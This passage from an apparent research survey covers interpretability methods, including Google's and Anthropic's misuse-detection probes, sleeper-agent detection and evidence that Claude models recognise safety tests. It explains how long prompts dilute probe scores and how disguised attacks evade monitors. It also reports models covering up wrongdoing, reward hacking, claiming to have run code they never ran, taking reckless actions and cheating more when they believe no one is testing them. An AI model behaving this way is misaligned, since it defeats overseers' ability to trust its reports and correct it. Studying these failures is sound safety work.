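where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.208 at 7 billion, 0.091 at 13 billion and 0.081 at 70 billion. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models support it, so no data remain to test its shape. It predicts almost no further decline above 13 billion parameters. At 1 billion it gives 1.66, which is impossible for a change in probability.

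Some of the decline may also come from how the effect was measured. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds of refusing raises the probability of refusal from 0.50 to 0.73 in a model that refuses half the time, but only from 0.90 to 0.96 in one that already refuses 90 percent of the time. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it at all three sizes, which fits this explanation. They suggest a different one, that the additional computation in larger models outweighs the vector's effect.

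Billa's count of steerable concepts needs a different caution, because it doesn't measure steering. Billa applied the model's output layer to the activations at earlier layers to see which word the model would predict from them. A concept counted as steerable if this gave the right word for more than 10 percent of prompts at the best layer. Billa also measured the actual effect of steering, as the average rise in the target word's probability:

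| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average effect of steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The count rises from 5 to 9, but the average effect is about the same at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion. Only the smallest model is clearly worse. The two measures can also give conflicting results for a single concept. On Gemma 2 2B, sentiment passed the 10 percent test, but steering raised the probability of the target word by at most 0.019, compared with 0.198 for the choice between Europe and Asia.

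Deshpande and colleagues wanted steered text as training data for safety classifiers, so they scored it on how clearly it showed the concept, how coherent it was and how varied its vocabulary was, and took the harmonic mean. They compared a smaller and a larger model on four concepts, using four ways of computing the steering vector. The smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 comparisons and the larger one in two. The other six were inconclusive.

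These results cover the same ten steering strengths for both models, so they don't show which model would do better if a developer chose the best strength for each. Steering at every layer may also disrupt a model more if it has more layers, because it adds a vector more times. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo and say that earlier evidence on model size is contradictory.

### How much tuning matters

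The same method can fail completely at one layer of a large model and succeed completely at another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) added a refusal direction to 11 models and counted how often the models refused harmless requests. They tried five strengths at each of three depths. The table shows the highest refusal rate in percent for four of the models.

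| Model | One quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A researcher who always steered at the middle layer would conclude that the method fails on the Qwen model. At the best setting tested, only Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, both small, scored below 88 percent. Ali and colleagues also studied refusal, but they tried every layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the decline they found. The difference more likely comes from the strength of the vector and from the prompts, since the refusal rate on harmless requests has plenty of room to rise.

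Other tuned methods work on large models. Beaglehole and colleagues steered at every layer of models with up to 70 billion parameters and chose the strength for each concept and model. In an announcement from UC San Diego, the researchers report that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Herbster and colleagues also chose the layer and strength carefully for their honesty steering, which worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

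Some larger models may nevertheless resist steering. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* describes models that drift off topic under steering, acknowledge the mistake and then give a better answer while the steering continues. Larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models did this more often, though AE Studio calls the evidence preliminary. The accompanying paper, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), focuses on Llama 3.3 70B. They steered it with irrelevant concepts, such as body positions during a maths question, and didn't test harmful ones.

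*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that steering improved the performance of small models in languages other than English, but that simple activation addition gave less stable results in larger models.

The studies don't show that interpretability methods generally work better or worse as models grow. A recipe that worked on a small model may fail on a larger one, but retuning it fixes at least some of these failures.

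### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Billa found that small models can help with part of this tuning. The output-layer test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted which concepts would be steerable in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Armstrong and colleagues tried something more ambitious and moved the tools themselves between models. Their 11 models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, they followed the same steps:

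1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and store the activations.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's.
3. Build a tool in the source model from labelled examples.
4. Pass the tool through the map and use it in the target, without any labels from the target.

They did this with three tools. The refusal direction changes what the model writes. The correctness direction scores possible answers to multiple-choice questions from the science test ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA. The sentiment probe classifies reviews from SST-2.

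For refusal and correctness, the table gives recovery, which is the carried tool's effect as a percentage of the effect of the target's own tool. A negative value means using the carried tool to choose answers gave lower accuracy than the model had without it. For sentiment, it gives accuracy, and guessing would score 50 percent.

| Prompts for fitting the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
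|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| General questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| General, plus prompts from the task | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Target's own tool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.5 |

All three tools transferred well with a suitable map. With the general map, the transferred sentiment probe kept about 80 percent of the original's advantage over guessing, but the refusal direction kept 54 percent of its effect and the ARC direction only 16 percent. Testing the general map only on film reviews would therefore have overstated how well it transfers the other two tools.

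Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how well the prompts cover the tool's direction. Suppose two models represent everything identically and the refusal direction is (3, 4). If the activations for the fitting prompts vary only in the first coordinate, the map learns nothing about the second and carries the direction over as (3, 0). The coverage score compares the length of the covered part with the length of the whole, here 3/5 = 0.6, and the carried direction is 53 degrees off. When the two models correspond linearly, the error obeys

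sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where θ is the angle between the carried direction and the target's own, c is the coverage score and κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the tool and the pair of models. In the example, κ is 1.

The refusal direction had a coverage score of 0.88 with general questions alone and 0.995 after harmful and harmless prompts were added. If κ were 1, this would reduce the largest possible error from 28 degrees to 6. In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the effect on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

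Covering the right subject isn't enough. The general prompts already included 600 ARC questions, but without answer options, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

The size difference between the two models hardly mattered. With task prompts in the map, a refusal direction from Llama 3.2 1B had 101 percent of the effect of Llama 3.1 70B's own direction, and transfer the other way reached 96 percent. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless prompts were usually enough, although the worst sample recovered only 44 percent.

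Earlier attempts gave weaker results. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal with 20 ordered pairs of models. Vectors transferred from another model produced the intended effect in 71 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for the target's own vectors and 66 percent for the baseline, but the advantage over the target's own vectors was not statistically significant. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Gemma 2 2B's own vector for Bulgarian scored 0.31, while one transferred from the 9-billion-parameter version scored only 0.01. Transfer was better for languages that are common in web text, which is consistent with the coverage explanation.

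Transferring a tool from another model isn't always worth the effort. A refusal direction built directly in the target model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97 percent of the effect. Transfer saves more work for sentiment, where a probe transferred through a map using only ten unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than a new probe trained on ten labelled ones. Armstrong and colleagues did not test SAE features or circuits, and they used the correctness and sentiment tools only to read activations.

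### From open models to frontier models

None of these studies tested a model close to frontier size. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters in Billa's Pythia comparison, 14 billion in Boxo and colleagues' study, 32 billion in Deshpande and colleagues' and 72 billion in Armstrong and colleagues'. In the Llama 2, evaluation-awareness and Beaglehole studies, the largest had 70 billion. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but the largest open model in Cooney and colleagues' comparison had 1 trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Armstrong and colleagues' largest.

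Frontier models also differ from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in more than size. Many use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some of the parameters for each token, so a trend in total parameters may not apply to them. Frontier models have also had much more training in reasoning and agentic tasks than those two model families, which date from 2024.

Outsiders can't use Armstrong and colleagues' method to close this gap, because fitting the map requires the target's activations. Companies can study their own models, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do with Gemini and Claude, but everyone else needs to know whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta with 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

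The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. The researchers recorded each model's log-odds of answering yes, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change. This deletion form of feature attribution works on a closed model if the company reveals the probabilities of the possible answers. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means one model's scores perfectly predict the other's.

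The median was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and it fell to 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the text.

The gap between answers and explanations is partly an artifact, though. If two models usually answer yes-or-no questions correctly, their scores will correlate even if their degrees of confidence are otherwise unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the correlation was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions. Among the subset of these that both models answered correctly, it was lower for answers (0.21) than for deletions (0.56).

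Models with similar internals did not necessarily have similar explanations. The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely (median 0.90), but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's deletion effects (0.002). An auditor who compared only attention would wrongly conclude that the models used the text in the same way.

An open model can still be a useful stand-in for a closed one on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 percent of the time. Picking at random would be right 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63 percent of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen picked the right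 sentence only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which it predicted GPT-4o well.

The comparison covered only tasks with a few fixed answers. It also left out Claude and GPT-5, because their developers don't reveal answer probabilities to users.

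## What has worked inside deployed frontier models?

Most of the evidence on interpretability methods in Gemini and Claude comes from their developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both companies have described probes for detecting dangerous requests. Anthropic also examines the internals of new Claude models before release, partly to find out whether the models recognise safety tests without saying so.

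In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found an early hint that simple probes might be useful in deployed frontier models. They studied "sleeper agents", model organisms that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. They built a probe from yes and no answers to generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Without any examples of the trigger, the probe separated triggered behaviour from ordinary behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe transferred from very simple data, but nobody had deployed these models, and an artificial trigger may make the behaviour unusually easy to detect. Generic probes did much worse on Cooney and colleagues' newer model organisms.

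### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at a layer halfway through the model. The task is difficult because cybersecurity defenders ask similar questions, as do ordinary programmers to some extent. Using a second language model to check every prompt might double the cost if it were as capable as the first.

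The researchers built and tested each probe in four steps:

1. They trained it on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually became malicious. None of the training prompts were long.
2. They repeated the training from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.
3. They set the threshold on validation data too, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.
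4. They tested the probe on nine kinds of prompt, each of which differed in some way from the training and validation data.

For example, the ordinary prompts in the training data came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test data came from another. All of these test prompts were about coding, and none of the validation prompts were. Other test sets contained long conversations, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and prompts that disguise their purpose. Two sets contained very long prompts, in which large amounts of public code surround a short request. The harmless prompts in these two sets averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

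The simplest probe was linear and averaged its scores over all the tokens. It missed 13.7 percent of the short attacks and 99.1 percent of the long ones.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

An invented example shows how length can hide a request from this probe. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 3, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. A prompt of 100 tokens, half of them harmful, averages

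(50 × 3 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1

and the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9998, almost exactly what a completely harmless prompt would get.

Even if an attention probe learned to give each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens would still have only about 5 percent of the total weight in the long prompt.

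Another option is to use the highest score of any token instead of the average. Extra harmless text can't lower that score, but each additional token could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas. Their selected probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

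s = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens that end at position t. The actual probe does this with ten sets of weights. The table compares the probe with other detectors, in percent. The last column is a combined error over all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Combined error |
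|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
| Selected probe, runs of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

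The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe would have missed seven. If so, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 6 percent, so it may not be better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on these prompts. The difference between its miss rate and the linear probe's is far too large to be due to chance.

Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers trained the linear probe. In a separate test on public data, it did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression, and they suspect their training settings suited only larger probes. But the attention probe didn't have this disadvantage and still missed 88 percent of the long attacks, so dilution is a real problem.

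Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it costs 22 times as much. An automated search with AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with a language model, tested about 2,500 designs. The search independently found probes that use the highest-scoring tokens, and the best of these missed 4.8 percent of the long attacks.

Even with better handling of length, the selected probe missed 26 percent of the attacks that developed over several turns, for which the training data contained only 41 examples. It also missed 42 percent of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them, while the prompted Flash model missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

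Google has since put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini. But the published error rates come from the test sets, and the researchers give no figures for how the probes performed after launch.

### Asking a language model about the uncertain cases

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about equally accurate on short attacks, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score s:

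- If s is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If s is at or above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as an attack.
- If s is in between, the language model decides.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model, which increases the cost. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error, below that of either detector alone. This is possible because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so having Flash decide every case would introduce new mistakes. The researchers also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

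The saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The error bars of most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting using the test data, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

### Would an easy benchmark have picked the right probe?

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets from the SAE study by Kantamneni and colleagues. The training and test texts came from the same source. This lets us check whether a developer could have chosen the right design for Gemini from ordinary classification results.

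The table gives AUROC on the public data and, for comparison, the share of long attacks that each design missed in the Gemini test.

| Probe design | News about politics | Median of nine public tasks | Long attacks on Gemini missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.98 | 0.983 | 87.9% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.98 | 0.983 | 4.8% |
| Selected probe, runs of ten tokens | 0.98 | 0.979 | 3.0% |

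On the politics news task, all eleven probes in the comparison scored 0.97 or 0.98, including the poorly trained linear probe. Across the nine tasks, the plain attention probe narrowly ranked first. A developer who relied on this ranking could easily have chosen a probe that misses seven of every eight long attacks.

The public data correctly favoured attention probes over linear ones, and Kramár and colleagues think attention probes may be the best choice when the data in use resembles the training data. The comparison changes the model and the concept as well as the text length, so it doesn't isolate the cause by itself. But short texts can't reveal a weakness that appears only in very long ones, so even a perfect score on AG News would not have ruled it out.

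### Anthropic's first screen

Anthropic uses a linear probe for a similar purpose in Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generate the training examples from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what Claude may discuss.

The probe reads all of Claude's layers and scores the conversation while Claude is still writing its reply. This complicates training because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations begin identically and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would teach the probe to give their shared opening a 50 percent chance of being harmful, although the opening is harmless.

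The researchers dealt with this by weighting the training error at each token:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ)

where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and the sum covers all the positions. If the score is −3 during the opening and 3 in the harmful part, a position in the harmful part gets about 400 times as much weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a conversation that stays harmless, a confident alarm gets a large weight and so a large penalty. The averaging over 16 tokens keeps one odd token from causing an alarm, much like Google's runs of ten.

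Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with separate language models they had trained as classifiers. They tested on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past the safeguards, with each detector set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats. The probe let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed, which was nearly as good as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier a third of Haiku's size. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The test also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether this probe avoids the dilution found in Google's million-token prompts.

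The probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of a model like Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to the Haiku classifier. The final score is a weighted average, 55 percent probe and 45 percent classifier. The two make fairly different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The table compares it with earlier versions.

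| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of the system with the probe is therefore 0.05 percent, which Cunningham and colleagues also give in the abstract of the conference version. Without the probe, the rate is 0.036 percent. Adding the probe slightly increased refusals but cut the compute required to about an eighth. Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the extra compute at about 1 percent of what running Claude Opus 4 requires.

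The announcement also describes an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent in Anthropic's original work to 0.05 percent. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is 32 percent.

Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5 percent) to the second stage, and about 500 were refused. The researchers don't report how many of the refused queries were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through in ordinary use.

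Evidence on missed attacks comes from people Anthropic invited to attack the system. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier version without a probe. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 48 percent of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. The result does support the claim that the system with the probe, which uses much less compute, is not dramatically weaker.

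Google and Anthropic both show that simple probes can help detect misuse in a frontier model. But both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of the kind of misuse they wanted to detect, using the model they wanted to protect or a closely related one. They also set thresholds on ordinary chats and used a stronger classifier for doubtful cases. Probes trained on one public dataset of harmful prompts often fail on another, but the companies' probes had to generalize much less than that. Their results also give no reason to think that a high score on film reviews predicts success in production.

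Topic classification has one direct use in deployed safeguards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards begin with a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation is about a field such as biology, and only then apply a check that takes more compute.

### Looking for unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic also uses interpretability for a harder task, detecting when a model recognises a safety test. Such a model may behave better than it otherwise would, and it may not mention the test even in its written reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for signs of recognition in the model's activations and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The methods changed considerably during 2026.

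The April card for Claude Mythos Preview relied partly on SAEs. According to *Section 4b*, from an outside digest of the card, an automated system identified SAE features for deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to get a high score). The system then regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored them with these features.

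*White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the digest, describes two episodes in which early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing while features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. These activations are useful leads for an investigator, but the features' labels may be imprecise. A feature labelled "concealment" might also respond to text about concealment, and the "living room" feature turned out to respond only to English.

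To study the model's awareness of being tested, the card used vectors built from contrasting examples and a tool that describes activations in words. In about 6.5 percent of turns in Anthropic's behavioural audit, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model took the scenario for a safety evaluation, although it never wrote this. The early versions examined with SAEs may differ from the released model.

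In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's card for the model, reports that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes on coding tasks where the grading was easy to exploit. The agency says this awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

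### Descriptions in place of features

By September, the main tool was the natural-language autoencoder, a network that takes the activation at one token and writes a description of what it represents. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the procedure has three steps:

1. A Claude model reads a transcript together with the descriptions and looks for places where they differ from what the model under study wrote, or go beyond it.
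2. Claude groups these findings into patterns of behaviour and rates how informative the internal evidence is about the model's motives.
3. People review the patterns and the transcripts that the system flags.

In one coding session, the model couldn't run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs". Descriptions of its activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". This is fairly convincing because the transcript independently proves there were no runs. Lie-detector benchmarks often lack such independent proof.

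Another example is harder to verify. The model behaved well while giving emotional support to a dependent user over many simulated months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model briefly considered in its reasoning whether the situation was a role-play or a test, which lends the descriptions some support. However, the tool's descriptions can be fluent but wrong, and there is no record of what the model believed at the time.

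Anthropic lists eight further patterns, including leaving out a caveat that the model considered important and treating a user as having approved an action when they hadn't. It gives no rates, and couldn't have estimated meaningful ones from these transcripts because its monitoring had already flagged most of them as concerning. All the activations came from an early version of the model. Anthropic says the findings resemble those from earlier models and doesn't regard any as a sign of significant misalignment.

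### The numbers for Claude Mythos 5.2

The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gives rates of evaluation awareness, which the blogger cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the descriptions connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action.

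Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of the transcripts. Among earlier models, Opus 5.5 did so in 36 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent. These figures suggest that the rate has risen, but they can't be compared with the 6.5 percent for Mythos Preview, because that figure is based on single turns and a different criterion.

The criterion also requires the awareness to "shape a substantive choice". The method can't establish this causal claim, because the judge only reads descriptions and decides whether such a connection seems likely. Establishing it would take a causal test like the one Tigges and colleagues ran on sentiment. Researchers would weaken the model's representation of being in a test and run the same scenario again. In the card, cheema found little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction.

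A small outside experiment addressed this question without access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

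This supports the idea that believing it is being tested affects the newer model more. But the evidence comes from one deliberately obvious task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model it is being tested is also different from letting it work this out. On another task, with accidental flaws in the grading, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

These results make good behaviour in an audit harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

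### Steering as a safeguard

In June, Anthropic nearly made steering an everyday safeguard. When it released Claude Fable 5, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would use steering, among other measures, to avoid helping people develop competing frontier models, without telling the user. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the reaction was very negative, and within 48 hours Anthropic replaced the plan with a visible switch to an older model. The corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also record the change.

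The announcement suggests that Anthropic considered steering reliable enough for some real conversations, but it doesn't show how well the method worked. The objection was to the secrecy, because a user who gets a worse answer from a steered model can't distinguish it from an ordinary failure. A refusal or a change of model is easy to notice.

### Who can check these results?

Other researchers can repeat the part of the Google study that uses Gemma and public datasets, but not the main experiment, which needs Gemini's activations, private user traffic and attack requests that Google's experts collected. They also can't reproduce the refusal rate in Anthropic's system or any of the findings about Claude's activations in the system cards.

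Access to the model through its public interface is enough to test its behaviour, as peralice did, but not claims about its internals. Even professional evaluators often have little more access. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses frontier models, based its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on such access and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The evaluation assessed the model's ability to do AI research and didn't cover the interpretability results.

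Some of the missing evidence would be easy for the companies to provide. Google could publish the false alarm rate of its probes since launch, and Anthropic could report how often people who see only the transcript agree with what its tools find in the activations. Sharing the activations for a fixed set of transcripts would be more useful, because outside researchers could test whether a simple probe or a different descriptive tool produces the same result.

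## What should a more informative test suite contain?

Even if companies shared activations, researchers would still need common tasks and scores to compare their methods. Six public suites supply some of these. They test whether a method can locate part of a computation, how good a sparse autoencoder is, what else steering a model changes, and whether an investigator can discover a model's hidden behaviour.

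### Locating a computation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from ARC. Its four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit them for scoring on a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names that never appear in the public data.

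One part of the benchmark scores circuits. It replaces the activations outside a proposed circuit C with those from a contrasting prompt and computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed one, f is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this at ten circuit sizes and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1, so the best possible score is 0. Random circuits score about 0.7.

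The most familiar task, identifying indirect objects, no longer separates the better methods. On Llama, three versions of attribution patching all score 0.01 on it, but they score 0.18, 0.22 and 0.37 on the harder ARC questions.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable. In 17 + 25 = 42, adding the last digits produces a carry of 1, while 30 + 47 = 77 has no carry. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. No method did this reliably. The best result was 65 percent on Llama, and the results on Gemma 2 2B were at chance. The methods may have failed because these models don't use a carry at all.

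Distributed alignment search, the supervised method that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, did best overall. In one test, the goal was to find where Llama represents the position of the correct option in the easier ARC questions. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search succeeded 74 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a selection of ordinary activation entries and 55 percent for a selection of SAE features.

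Causal scores also have faults. Geng and colleagues edited known circuits and found that the score depends heavily on what replaces the excluded activations. On a year-completion task, the circuit that behaved less like the model scored higher in 4 percent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53 percent when they were zeros. MIB takes its replacements from other prompts, which is the safer choice.

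*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of uncertain circuits by training 86 small transformers to carry out given algorithms using known circuits. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs, rewards the model when the chosen components respond as the algorithm predicts, and penalises it when any other component affects the answer. On 16 of these models, a circuit-finding method called ACDC clearly beat one version of another method, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a comparison that earlier work had left unclear. But each model performs only one task, and the one that identifies indirect objects has just six layers, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on a frontier model, though failure probably indicates a basic fault in the method.

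### Scoring sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Researchers usually compare designs by how accurately they rebuild the activations from a few active features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, did worse than two other designs by that standard, but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual numbers of active features.

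One of the eight measures is how well probes trained on a few SAE features perform ordinary classification tasks. The probes identify the sentiment and product category of Amazon reviews, the topic of AG News items, and properties such as language and profession in three other datasets. The scores barely differed between SAE designs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the suite, including a newer version of the probe test. Two that depend on deleting features did badly. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. One of them gave an average score of 0.094 at a common setting, but the scores of two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable.

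Chanin also trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most dependable measure was the newer probe test, which uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. Easy classification tasks can therefore be more useful in large numbers than one at a time, although even this test separated similar variants poorly.

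Artificial data offers another check. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from known features, so they can test directly whether an SAE has recovered them. One SAE design reconstructed the activations more accurately without learning the true features, so it would have looked better on reconstruction scores alone. They present the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of features is unlikely to work on a language model.

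### Steering with side effects and fixed settings

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how steering one kind of behaviour affects the others. The suite covers nine safety perspectives with 18 datasets, and they applied five steering methods to models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. If y is a score before steering and y′ the score after it, the two main measures are

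effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) on the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² on all the other datasets)

Suppose steering raises a bias score from 0.90 to 0.95 and changes two unrelated scores by +0.06 and −0.08. Effectiveness is 0.5, because steering closed half the remaining gap to a perfect score. Entanglement is about 0.07, which includes the unintended improvement as well as the decline.

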